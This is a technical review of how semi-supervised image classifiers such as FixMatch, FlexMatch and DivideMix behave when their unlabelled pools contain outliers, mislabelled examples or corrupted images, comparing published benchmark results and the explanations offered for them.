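Suppose a network had only two weights, with labelled gradient g_s = (1, 0) and unlabelled gradient g_u = (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so the corrected unlabelled gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Adding this to g_s gives (1, 0.8), which keeps the full labelled gradient and the part of the unlabelled gradient that doesn't conflict with it. Ordinary training would use the uncorrected sum (0.4, 0.8), which makes much less progress on the labelled images. Fix-A-Step would use (1, 0) and discard the unlabelled gradient entirely.

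Chen, Shao and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step, the corrected update can't increase the loss on the labelled batch as long as the uncorrected weights stay fixed. By default, they correct only the feature extractor. The guarantee covers only a few images that the network may already have memorised, so test accuracy could still fall. The correction also leaves gradients at right angles to the labelled batch's gradient unchanged, so most of the noise from outliers gets through.

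Adding the correction to OpenMatch, IOMatch and DAC raised accuracy in all 27 cases (nine CIFAR settings per method), by 0.6 points on average. The largest gain was 2.0 points, for IOMatch on the animal task with five labels per class. Many of the gains are smaller than the spread between the three seeds, but all 27 are unlikely to be positive by chance alone. The correction made DAC take about 11% longer to train.

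The correction barely helped OpenMatch with five labels per class, the setting where OpenMatch was failing worst. Accuracy rose from 47.3% to 47.4%, while FixMatch reached 83.7% in the same tests. If conflicting gradients were OpenMatch's main problem, removing them should have helped much more. Over-rejection is a more convincing explanation, because correcting gradients has no effect on images that were left out of the loss.

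### Near and far outliers

One would expect the most obvious outliers to do the least harm, especially to methods with a detector. RE-SSL mostly shows the opposite. He and colleagues added 5,000 images from a single outlier class to the CIFAR-10 pool, taking the class either from CIFAR-10 itself (near outliers) or from the handwritten digits of MNIST (far outliers). Averaged over the five classes tested in each group, the accuracies in percent were:

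| Method | Clean pool | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2 | 63.2 | 69.1 |
| UDA | 64.5 | 62.6 | 64.0 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 60.8 | 59.7 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 69.9 | 60.3 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| VAT | 71.0 | 63.4 | 57.1 |

Of the 14 methods, ten did worse with digits than with near outliers, and UASD, which hardly uses the pool, did equally well with both. The other three did better with digits: FixMatch, Fix-A-Step and UDA, an older method that trains on strongly augmented copies much as FixMatch does. The difference was slight for UDA, and He and colleagues name only the first two as exceptions.

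MTCF's result is the strangest. Digits lowered its accuracy by 17 points, to below the baseline, although it is designed to detect outliers and a white digit on a black background should be among the easiest to detect in a set of animals and vehicles.

FixMatch's gain of 8.5 points over its clean pool is consistent across digits. Its accuracy was between 68.9% and 70.4% for each of the five digits, and it stayed near 69% when He and colleagues mixed several together. The comparison with the clean pool is less reliable, because FixMatch's clean result in RE-SSL was oddly low. The digits may be merely harmless, and the clean runs may have gone badly for some other reason. *C-Score* also found small gains for FixMatch with small amounts of digits and noise, though within the spread between seeds.

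He and colleagues explain the general pattern by distance. They argue that outliers do less damage the closer they are to the known classes, and that very close ones can even help, as blended images do in mixup. This is plausible, since a network can learn about wheels from trucks and use that to recognise cars, but it can't learn much about cars from the digit 7. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't explain why FixMatch shows the opposite pattern.

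The confidence threshold could explain FixMatch's behaviour. If digits rarely reach 0.95, they rarely enter FixMatch's loss. FlexMatch and FreeMatch lower their thresholds during training, so they may let more digits in. VAT, MTCF and OpenMatch apply some loss to images without any threshold. *C-Score* measured how often outliers pass the threshold, but it found tiny rates for both near and far outliers, so its figures neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

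A threshold alone would make the digits harmless, but it wouldn't explain the gain. Rejected digits also dilute the unlabelled loss, to about half its usual weight if they make up half of the pool, and this slows confirmation bias. That might well help a FixMatch that had done no better than the baseline on a clean pool. A test could replace the digits with blank images or halve λ on the clean pool. If either gave the same 70%, the gain would not depend on the digits themselves.

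Outliers helped in a few other cases too. UDA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 38.0% to 39.6% as He and colleagues added more outliers, but it stayed below the baseline of 42.2%. They also tested ORCA and SORL, which have to classify images from the known classes and sort the outliers into new ones. Adding outliers improved both methods' accuracy on the known classes.

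## Wrong labels and corrupted images

An outlier has no correct label among the known classes. Other images do have one, but somebody gave them the wrong label, or something damaged the picture. Researchers call all of this "noise", although it covers three different problems:

- **Wrong labels in the labelled set**, like the husky labelled as a wolf.
- **Damaged or restyled images in the unlabelled pool**, like greyscale scans when the labelled images are in colour.
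- **Damaged images at test time**, when the training data are fine but the classifier later has to deal with blurred or foggy photographs.

*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses "noisy labels" in yet another sense, to mean the network's own pseudo-labels. The method sorts these by confidence into three groups and trains a separate small add-on to a pretrained network for each group. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, which occurs even when every human label is correct.

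### One wrong label in four

With 400 labels per class, a single wrong label is 0.25% of a class. With four labels per class, it is 25%.

Even a careful labeller can cause trouble when each class has only four labels. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a class has a 66% chance of having no wrong labels and a 5% chance of having at least two. Across ten classes, the chance that at least one class has half or more of its labels wrong is 42%, rising to 86% at a 20% error rate. With 400 labels per class, a 20% error rate gives about 80 wrong labels in each class, and the correct ones are almost certainly a large majority.

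People also tend to confuse similar classes, which is worse than random mistakes. If 40% of dogs are labelled "cat", a random sample of four dogs has a 52% chance of including at least two of these mistakes. In a sample of 400, about 240 dogs would still have the right label.

In FixMatch, a wrong label can spread through the unlabelled pool. Each step uses 64 labelled images, so with 40 labels the network sees each one about 1.7 million times over a full run, which is more than enough to memorise a dog labelled as a cat. Labelled images normally counteract wrong pseudo-labels, but this one reinforces them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs. If each of the four labelled dogs determined the pseudo-labels of the quarter of the dogs most like it, 1,250 dogs would be pseudo-labelled as cats. That is 2.5% of the pool, the same as the share of wrong labels in the labelled set, but it is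 a quarter of the dogs, and the network would probably misclassify a similar share of the dogs in the test set.

The pool can also limit the damage. If the other three dog photos have already made the network confident that those 1,250 images show dogs, the images get the right pseudo-label. The network then memorises the mislabelled photo as an exception and learns nothing general from it. This is more likely when there are many correct labels.

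### FixMatch with wrong labels

*Certainty Driven Consistency Loss on Multi-Teacher Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) replaced 20%, 30% or 50% of 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. A network trained on the labels alone overfitted to the wrong ones, and its accuracy fluctuated a lot. Mean Teacher, which also used the unlabeled images, was less affected, though its performance still suffered.

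Goel, Jiao and Massiah (2022), in *PARS*, tested FixMatch with 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from CIFAR-100. They corrupted 50% or 90% of the labels at random and used the remaining training images as the unlabelled pool. The table gives accuracies in percent. Its first row comes from the original FixMatch experiments by Sohn and colleagues, which used the same numbers of labels without corruption.

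| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | CIFAR-100, 50% noise | CIFAR-100, 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, clean labels | 95.7 | 95.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| FixMatch | 82.7 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 22.0 |
| DivideMix | 66.0 | 37.1 | 25.2 | 8.0 |
| DivideMix with the pool | 74.3 | 40.7 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| PARS | 95.3 | 70.3 | 76.3 | 48.9 |

The noise rates overstate the number of wrong labels. Goel and colleagues write that a corrupted label always changes to a different class. But with ten classes and 90% noise, every image would then be equally likely to get any label, and no method could do better than guessing. They probably drew the new labels from all ten classes, including the correct one. In that case, 55% of the labels would be correct at "50% noise" and 19% at "90% noise".

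At 50% noise, FixMatch has about 2,200 correct labels, yet its accuracy is lower than the 86.2% that Sohn and colleagues got with only 40 clean ones. The two studies used different code, and results with 40 labels vary a lot. Still, the 1,800 wrong labels seem to do much more harm than 1,800 missing labels would. Someone with time to check labels would probably do better to check a few hundred carefully and use the other images without labels.

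Goel and colleagues do not report a network trained on the 4,000 noisy labels alone, so there is no exact supervised baseline. They do report supervised training on all 50,000 images at the same noise rates, which reached 79.4% and 42.7% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% and 10.1% on CIFAR-100. FixMatch beat all four results with a twelfth or a fifth of the labels. A supervised network with those fewer labels would surely do worse still, so FixMatch almost certainly did not collapse. These results do not show what happens with four labels per class, where there is no large majority of correct labels to limit the effect of the wrong ones.

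### Treating suspect labels as missing

The best-known remedy for wrong labels turns the problem into semi-supervised learning: it finds the labels that look wrong, deletes them and treats those images as unlabelled. Junnan Li and Steven Hoi, two of CoMatch's designers, developed this idea with Richard Socher in DivideMix (2020). *SelectMix* (2025) summarises the core of the method, which works as follows:

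1. Two networks train briefly on all the labels, including the wrong ones. Networks tend to learn patterns that many images share before they memorise exceptions, so images with correct labels soon have a lower loss.
2. DivideMix computes the loss of each image on its given label and fits two bell curves to the losses, one for low values and one for high values.
3. Images that probably belong to the low curve keep their labels. The others become unlabelled.
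4. Each network trains with MixMatch on the split that the other network produced. This makes it harder for a network to confirm its own sorting mistakes.

Suppose the network gives a photo of a dog probabilities of 0.70 for dog and 0.10 for cat. The loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 if the label is "dog" and −ln 0.10 = 2.30 if it is "cat", so the wrong label is easy to spot. Losses between these values are harder to classify, and the result depends on how the losses are distributed. Suppose the losses of correctly labeled images follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, those of wrongly labeled images follow one with a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and half of the images belong to each group. An image with a loss of 0.8 then has a 76% chance of having a correct label. At a loss of 1.0, the chance is only 14%.

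DivideMix, a method built to handle wrong labels, reached 94.6% accuracy at 50% label noise and 76.0% at 90% when trained with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. With 4,000 labels, it reached 66.0% and 37.1% at the same noise levels. Part of the drop comes from having fewer images, since the standard method trains only on images that came with a label. But when Goel and colleagues gave it the rest of the training set as well, it was 8 to 14 points behind FixMatch, which has no defence against wrong labels, on CIFAR-10, and it got worse on CIFAR-100.

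DivideMix's weak point is probably its first step, sorting right labels from wrong ones by their loss. This only works if the network learns something general before it memorises the labels. With few images per class, the network has little to learn from and can easily memorise them all. With only 40 labels, it could fit every label almost immediately, and right and wrong labels would both have a loss near zero. DivideMix would also have to estimate two bell curves from 40 loss values, and each correct label it deleted by mistake would remove a quarter of the labels for that class.

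*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) describes the early memorising as a "warm-up obstacle". One solution is to train the network on the images without labels first, so that it has useful features before training on wrong labels begins. According to *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026), DivideMix-style training separates correct from wrong labels better after this stage when the noise is severe.

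### How PARS uses labels it doesn't trust

PARS instead keeps all the labels. During warm-up, it replaces cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to labels to which the network assigns low probability. One option is the mean absolute error, which for a single image equals 2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label.

Suppose a photo shows a dog, its label is "cat", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.01. The derivative of the loss with respect to the cat score is −0.99 for cross-entropy and −2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ −0.02 for the absolute error, so the gradient towards memorising the wrong label is about fifty times larger with cross-entropy. However, a network trained with the absolute error also learns slowly from correct labels that it finds hard.

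After the warm-up, PARS splits the images by the network's highest class probability, regardless of their labels. For images above 0.95, it trains the network on the given labels with the robust loss and on the pseudo-labels with cross-entropy. For the rest, PARS uses negative learning, which trains the network to give the label a low probability. The loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the network's probability for the label, so a "cat" label on one of these images teaches the network that the image is probably not a cat. PARS also applies negative learning to these images with a second label, drawn at random from the classes the network did not predict.

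Negative learning on the given labels is a strange choice at 50% noise, because more than half of the labels are correct, and many doubtful images surely have correct labels. It seems to do little harm in practice. With all 50,000 labels, removing negative learning lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise and by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 at 90% noise. Removing the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 9 and 32 points in the same two settings, so most of the improvement comes from pseudo-labeling, which PARS shares with ordinary semi-supervised learning.

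On CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise, PARS also did about as well with 10,000 labels and a pool of unlabelled images (76.3%) as with 50,000 labels and no pool (75.3%). But these results come from the method's own designers, who report the best test accuracy of any epoch. This can inflate the scores when some labels are wrong, because test accuracy often peaks before the network memorises the wrong labels.

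### Finding wrong labels when there are only a few

Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, studied much smaller labelled sets. They found that DivideMix and similar methods "performed poorly" when most images have no label and some of the few labels are wrong. Their solution still sorts labels, but without training a deep network to do it.

They start from the area under the margin (AUM), an existing score calculated for each image during training. The margin is the raw score of the given label minus the highest raw score of any other class. If a dog labelled "cat" has a cat score of 1.0 and a dog score of 3.5, its margin is −2.5. With the correct label it would be +2.5. The AUM is the sum of an image's margins over the early epochs, and it tends to be low for mislabelled images.

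To set the cutoff for low scores, the method gives some images a made-up class. These labels are certainly wrong, so their scores show what to expect from other wrong labels.

On small sets, the original AUM method flagged most labels as wrong. Shafir and colleagues computed image features with a network trained without labels and trained only a linear classifier on top of them. They also stopped training earlier and lowered the cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with random noise, this version estimated the noise rate quite accurately with as few as two correct labels per class. At 50% noise, that would mean 400 labels in total, half of them wrong.

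This probably works because the features never depended on the labels, so wrong labels can't distort them. A mislabelled dog image still lies among the other dog images, and a linear classifier can't easily give it a different label from its neighbours. The method is weaker when the neighbours are mislabelled too. Shafir and colleagues point out that images that are hard to label tend to lie close together, so human labelling errors form clusters. Their test also used labelled images chosen as typical, and a random sample might be harder to sort.

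### Greyscale images in the pool

Corrupted unlabelled images can cause errors even when every human label is correct, because the network has to label pictures that don't look like the labelled ones. An adversary may also choose or alter the unlabelled images. Guo and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate threat in their survey.

Jia and colleagues tested a simple form of damage on CIFAR-10. They labelled 20 colour images per class and replaced between none and all of the pool with greyscale images. The test images stayed in colour. The accuracies below are in percent, and the worst result is the lowest at any of the six mixing levels:

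| Method | Colour pool | Average | Worst | Worst minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | +4.2 |
| Π-Model | 51.1 | 50.0 | 48.5 | +1.2 |
| CAFA | 50.2 | 48.4 | 46.9 | −0.4 |
| SoftMatch | 66.1 | 55.9 | 45.3 | −2.0 |
| FixMatch | 55.1 | 51.7 | 43.0 | −4.3 |
| FreeMatch | 64.5 | 55.5 | 42.3 | −5.0 |
| MTCF | 62.5 | 49.6 | 31.6 | −15.7 |

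FixMatch collapses, with accuracy falling from 55.1% to 43.0%. Plain pseudo-labelling is robust here and, unlike many stable methods, also gains four to five points from the unlabelled pool. SoftMatch has the highest average, so it would be the better choice for someone who expects only part of the pool to be grey.

FixMatch's average is only 3.4 points below its result on the colour pool, but its worst result is 12.1 points below. If the worst result comes from the all-grey pool, the four mixed pools must have averaged about 52.4%, and most of the drop would come from losing the last colour images.

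Greyscale images probably do harm in two ways. First, the network has learned from labelled colour images, so it makes more mistakes when it labels grey ones. For example, it can't use colour to tell a green frog from a brown deer when both appear in grey. Second, even when the pseudo-label is right, the network learns to recognise the class without colour. If all the unlabelled images are grey, only the 200 labelled images show how colour helps, and the test images are all in colour.

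### Photographs from another collection

Accuracy fell less on Image-CLEF, a set of photographs from different collections. Jia and colleagues used 100 labelled images from one collection and replaced part or all of the unlabelled pool with images of the same classes from another. When the labelled images came from ImageNet and the replacements from Caltech, most methods lost no more than one or two points from their clean-pool accuracy, even at their worst. FixMatch fell from 90.5% to 88.7%, compared with 90.9% for a supervised baseline. FreeMatch, MTCF and FlexMatch dropped further, from 91.6% to 83.2%, 90.4% to 85.5% and 92.1% to 89.3% respectively.

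It would be natural to credit a pretrained backbone for this stability. But Jia and colleagues list a single backbone for all their image experiments, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the greyscale test used it too. Several other differences probably matter more:

- **The gain was tiny to begin with.** FixMatch was already slightly below the baseline on the clean pool, so it had little to lose.
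- **The backbone suits these images better.** They resemble the ones it learned from, and some of the ImageNet test images may even have been among them. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide.
- **Training was much shorter.** Image-CLEF runs lasted 2,000 steps and CIFAR runs 100,000, so wrong pseudo-labels had far less time to reinforce themselves.
- **The photographs kept their colour.** A picture from another collection looks different but loses no information in the way a greyscale one does.

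No experiment separates these explanations. The other pairs of collections also show that the small drops don't hold in general. In the table, the first collection supplies the labelled and test images and the second supplies the foreign images. Each cell gives the accuracy on the clean pool and then the worst accuracy, in percent:

| Collections | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | FreeMatch | CAFA |
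|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Caltech | 90.9 | 90.5, 88.7 | 91.6, 83.2 | 89.2, 88.9 |
| ImageNet, Pascal | 90.9 | 90.5, 88.9 | 87.6, 82.4 | 89.7, 88.7 |
| Caltech, ImageNet | 94.5 | 95.7, 94.3 | 94.7, 80.0 | 96.5, 96.0 |
| Caltech, Pascal | 94.5 | 95.7, 85.2 | 95.6, 77.7 | 96.0, 96.0 |
| Pascal, Caltech | 73.2 | 71.3, 61.1 | 70.4, 54.5 | 73.2, 71.9 |
| Pascal, ImageNet | 73.2 | 71.3, 71.3 | 70.8, 63.3 | 71.7, 71.5 |

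FixMatch loses about ten points on two of the six pairs. Its worst result is below the baseline on all six, though by only 0.2 points on one. FreeMatch always loses at least five points. Even with a good backbone and short training, foreign photographs can make results much worse, and it is hard to predict which ones will.

The clean results also vary by chance. In the first two rows, the clean pool contains only ImageNet images, so each method's two runs should be nearly the same experiment. FixMatch gets 90.5% in both, but FreeMatch gets 91.6% in one and 87.6% in the other. Differences of one or two points in this table therefore mean little.

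### Aligning the features

CAFA, from the 2021 paper *Universal Semi-Supervised Learning*, tries to remove the difference between the labelled and unlabelled images. It first scores the unlabelled images to filter out those from unknown classes, then uses adversarial training to align the features of the rest with those of the labelled images. Usually, a second small network learns to tell from an image's features which set it came from, while the feature extractor learns to make that impossible. If this succeeds, the features no longer contain the style of the collection, and a classifier trained on one set should work on the other.

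The version that Jia and colleagues tested brings in the alignment slowly. Its weight is

weight = exp(−5 × (1 − progress)²)

where progress rises from 0 to 1 over the first 8/15 of training. The weight starts at 0.007 and reaches 1 a little after the halfway point, when the features should be good enough to be worth aligning.

CAFA is stable, but its alignment step doesn't seem to explain much of that stability. CAFA loses at most 1.3 points on any Image-CLEF pair, and its worst result on the Caltech pairs is 1.5 points above the baseline. However, it builds on the Π-Model, which is also very stable. Compared with the Π-Model, CAFA's average accuracy is about one point higher on the two Caltech pairs, 0.8 to 1.7 points lower on three others and practically equal on the sixth. UASD, which has no alignment step, matches CAFA on the Caltech pairs with an average of 96.2%.

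Alignment may even do harm when the pool has lost information. On greyscale CIFAR-100, the Π-Model's accuracy never fell below 36.5%, close to the baseline of 36.8%, while CAFA's dropped to 31.6%. Making the features of colour and grey images indistinguishable may lead the network to ignore colour, which the test images still have. Alignment also assumes that the two sets contain similar mixes of classes. If the labelled images are mostly lynxes and the pool is mostly deer, matching their features could push those of deer towards those of lynxes.

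### Damaged images at test time

Whether an unusual pool helps or hurts depends on the images the classifier will later be used on. In the experiments above, the test images always look like the labelled ones, so a grey pool hurts. If the test images were grey too, the same pool would be the most useful data available.

The WILDS 2.0 benchmark (2021) covers this situation with real data, such as tissue scans from several hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras. The test images come from places that the labelled images don't cover, but the unlabelled pool can include images from those places. Even so, most of the methods tested, including FixMatch, did not consistently beat a baseline trained without the pool.

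Another common test is to damage the test images. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 test set, including blur, fog, random noise and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. FixMatch might do fairly well on some of them, because its strong augmentation already changes brightness and contrast during training. That augmentation includes no fog or random noise, so it would probably help less against those. A fair comparison would give the supervised baseline the same strong augmentation. Otherwise it would be unclear whether any advantage came from the unlabeled images or the augmentation.

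Fredriksson, Bosch and Olsson (2025), in *An empirical evaluation of deep semi-supervised learning*, recommend FreeMatch, SimMatch and SoftMatch partly for their results on "noisy datasets". To get these results, they took error rates that Microsoft had published for a standard benchmark and added random variation with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. They then checked whether this raised the odds of an error rate of 10% or less. They didn't train any networks on damaged images or wrong labels, so these results don't show how well the methods handle either.

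That test can make noise seem to help a worse method and hurt a better one. A method with an error of 12% never gets below 10% without the added variation, but does about 25% of the time with it. A method with an error of 8% always gets below 10% without the variation, but only 75% of the time with it.

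## Thresholds, weights and losses compared across methods

Every semi-supervised method needs a rule for how much to trust an unlabelled image. In one of the two stability benchmarks, He and colleagues argue that FixMatch collapses because its fixed confidence threshold doesn't suit complicated pools, and that FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch are more stable because they dropped it. In the other, Jia and colleagues suspect that thresholds in general contribute to the collapse, because training only on confident images may narrow the pool too much. A simpler explanation for much of the stability in both benchmarks could be that some methods gain little from unlabelled images, so they lose little when the images get worse.

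### One photo under eight rules

Suppose the network gives the weakly augmented copy of a photo probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for horse. The eight rules treat it as follows:

| Method | What happens to the photo |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | The threshold is always 0.95, so the photo stays out of the loss. |
| FlexMatch | Each class has its own threshold, which is lower for classes with few confident predictions. If cats have 80% as many as the leading class, their threshold is 0.76 and the photo counts fully. |
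| FreeMatch | The threshold follows the network's average confidence and then varies by class. With an average of 0.85 and a class factor of 0.9, it is 0.765 and the photo counts fully. |
| SoftMatch | There is no cut-off. With an average confidence of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the photo gets a weight of 0.61. |
| ICT (interpolation consistency training) | The network learns that a blend of two unlabelled images should get the same blend of their predictions, whatever the confidence. |
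| MixMatch | The method sharpens the prediction to about 0.96 cat, then blends the photo and this label with another image and its label. |
| UASD | The method averages its earlier predictions for the photo. If the average is below the threshold, the photo stays out. |
| MTCF | Every image has an outlier score, separate from its class probabilities. The photo counts if this score is low. |

Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *BidMatch*, give the formulas for FlexMatch and SoftMatch:

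FlexMatch threshold for class c = 0.95 × (confident predictions for c) / (confident predictions for the leading class)

SoftMatch weight = exp(−(confidence − μ)² / (2σ²)) if the confidence is below μ, otherwise 1

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's confidence on unlabelled images.

Adaptive rules are meant to help classes that lag behind when the unlabelled data match the labelled data, and they work in that setting. In an example in *BidMatch* with ten labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch averaged 48% accuracy after 100,000 training steps, with 0% on four classes and 6% on a fifth. The adaptive methods FlexMatch and SoftMatch averaged 71% and 79%.

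Outliers can distort an adaptive threshold. Suppose each of ten classes has 1,000 confident predictions, so every FlexMatch threshold is 0.95. If the model then confidently classifies 2,000 outliers as ships, the ship count rises to 3,000 and the threshold for every other class falls to 0.32. FlexMatch would train on guesses about cats and dogs made with as little as 32% confidence, even though no outlier was labelled as either. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on class counts.

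Chen, Fu and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but their results fit it. When house-number digits made up 10% of a CIFAR-10 pool, FlexMatch beat FixMatch by 79.1% to 74.6%. FixMatch led from 30% digits onwards, by 4.3, 3.7 and 1.1 points at the three highest levels. The standard deviations are about four to six points, so the evidence for FixMatch's lead is weak, but the results show no sign that adapting the threshold protects against digits.

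### Gains and losses in RE-SSL

RE-SSL trains 15 methods on 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images from five classes and adds outliers from the other five. The table covers all the methods except OpenMatch, which gains 9.6 points on the clean pool and has a slope of −0.211. Accuracies are in percent. "Outliers only" comes from the reverse experiment, in which He and colleagues removed all known-class images from the pool and kept the number of outliers constant.

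| Method | Clean pool | Gain over baseline | Heaviest contamination | Outliers only | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 61.7 | – | 61.7 | 61.7 | 0.000 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | +15.5 | 69.2 | 68.9 | −0.070 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | +15.3 | 63.8 | 62.6 | −0.107 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | +14.7 | 60.7 | 59.6 | −0.112 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | +14.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | −0.287 |
| MixMatch | 73.1 | +11.4 | 67.6 | 67.8 | −0.045 |
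| VAT | 71.0 | +9.3 | 63.9 | 64.0 | −0.063 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | +6.0 | 65.4 | 65.3 | −0.020 |
| Π-Model | 66.7 | +5.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 | −0.034 |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2 | +4.5 | 50.9 | 58.7 | −0.138 |
| CAFA | 65.2 | +3.5 | 64.0 | 63.7 | −0.013 |
| UDA | 64.5 | +2.8 | 55.2 | 54.3 | −0.082 |
| ICT | 61.8 | +0.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | +0.002 |
| UASD | 61.8 | +0.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 0.000 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | −0.5 | 36.5 | 41.9 | −0.223 |

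ICT and UASD have the flattest curves and gain 0.1 points each. They are stable because the pool hardly affects them, even when its images are useful. In the reverse experiment, their accuracy stayed within 0.3 points whether the pool contained all 25,000 available known-class images or none.

He and colleagues attribute ICT's stability to mixup, which blends images, and UASD's to its comparison of current and past predictions. Mixup can't be the whole reason for ICT's stability, because MixMatch and Fix-A-Step also blend images, yet MixMatch gains 11.4 points and Fix-A-Step collapses.

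In their study of outlier detection, Kong and colleagues left UASD and DS3L out of the comparison because both do worse than a network trained on the labeled data alone. The same method can therefore rank first for stability in one study and be excluded from another.

The rest of the table only partly supports the gain explanation. The correlation between clean-pool gain and slope is −0.31 across all 15 methods and −0.55 without FixMatch, whose clean result looks oddly low. In the CIFAR-10 outlier test of Jia and colleagues, where FixMatch has a normal clean result, the correlation between the gain and the drop to the worst result is 0.76 over 14 methods. A lucky clean run raises both the gain and the drop, which explains part of this correlation, but luck of one or two points can't explain much of it when the gains range from zero to 17.

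### Three methods that don't fit

FixMatch is the clearest exception in RE-SSL, because it gained nothing in the clean run and still lost 25 points. A method that gains little is protected only if the pool has little influence on the network. FixMatch's pool clearly had a lot of influence, and it probably produced no gain in the clean run because its good and bad effects cancelled out.

MTCF and MixMatch are exceptions in the other direction and kept about half of their gains under the heaviest contamination. When the pool contained only outliers, MTCF's gain over the baseline fell from 15.5 to 7.2 points and MixMatch's from 11.4 to 6.1. The remaining gain can't come from known-class images, because the pool had none.

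Two explanations seem plausible. The network may learn general features, such as edges and textures, from any photograph. Or the methods may train better on the labelled images, since blending images makes the 100 labelled ones harder to memorise. If the second explanation is right, a supervised baseline with mixup would close much of the gap, and these methods would look robust mainly because they are compared with a weak baseline. Running the mixup baseline would take little compute, but neither benchmark includes it.

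MixMatch did no better than the baseline on Semi-iNat, or on the animal task once mismatch exceeded 25%. Its good results in RE-SSL come from one dataset, since RE-SSL leaves it out of the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 results.

The two contamination columns are also surprisingly close, differing by at most 1.2 points for 11 of the 15 methods. The heaviest pool apparently contains 5,000 known-class images among 25,000 outliers, but most methods do no better with it than with a pool of outliers alone, so they no longer benefit from the known-class images.

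### The same threshold in stable and unstable methods

Jia and colleagues give each method's average drop from its clean-pool accuracy to its worst accuracy. They describe these as averages over various environments, but the image methods' values match the averages of just four tests to within 0.2 points: outliers and greyscale images, each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The photographs from other collections don't seem to count. Here are the same four tests with the supervised baseline added, in percentage points:

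| Method | Average gain on the clean pool | Average drop to the worst result | Average worst result minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UASD | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 3.4 | 1.4 | +2.0 |
| Π-Model | 2.4 | 2.1 | +0.3 |
| ICT | 0.1 | 2.2 | −2.1 |
| CAFA | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| VAT | 5.3 | 6.5 | −1.2 |
| UDA | 2.3 | 6.6 | −4.3 |
| MTCF | −1.4 | 11.8 | −13.2 |
| FlexMatch | 9.1 | 14.3 | −5.2 |
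| SoftMatch | 11.6 | 15.4 | −3.8 |
| FreeMatch | 11.8 | 15.6 | −3.8 |
| FixMatch | 5.6 | 16.4 | −10.8 |
| Fix-A-Step | 6.5 | 19.7 | −13.2 |

Jia and colleagues list a fixed threshold of 0.95 and an unlabelled loss weight of 1 for pseudo-labelling, UASD and FixMatch, but the average drops for these methods are 1.4, 0.2 and 16.4 points respectively. SoftMatch has no cut-off, and its drop is nearly as large as FixMatch's. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed thresholds are brittle.

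FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch, which adapt the threshold, gain about twice as much as FixMatch on clean pools. They are no more stable, since they fall about as far as FixMatch when the pool is contaminated. Because they start higher, they end up four to five points below the baseline at their worst, compared with eleven for FixMatch, and they would also do better than FixMatch on a mildly contaminated pool.

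Jia and colleagues also suggest that UDA is more stable than FixMatch because it applies thresholds to labelled as well as unlabelled images. The labelled threshold works in the opposite direction, leaving out images that the network already recognises confidently, to limit memorising. UDA loses less than FixMatch relative to the baseline (4.3 points against 10.8), so this explanation may be partly right. But UDA also gains less than half as much on clean pools, and its unlabelled threshold is lower (0.8) and still fixed.

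### Strong augmentation as the dividing line

Whether a method trains on strongly augmented copies of images separates the stable methods from the unstable ones better than the kind of threshold does. Seven of the RE-SSL methods train on them: FixMatch, FlexMatch, FreeMatch, SoftMatch, UDA, OpenMatch and Fix-A-Step. Their slopes on CIFAR-10 range from −0.082 to −0.287, while those of the other eight range from +0.002 to −0.070.

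In the CIFAR-10 outlier test of Jia and colleagues, the methods split in the same way. At their worst, those with strong augmentation lose 13.6 to 24.0 points and the others lose 0 to 11.7.

In RE-SSL, the group with strong augmentation gains 8.7 points on average and the other group 6.4. That gap is too small to explain why the first group's average slope is more than five times as steep (−0.166 against −0.030).

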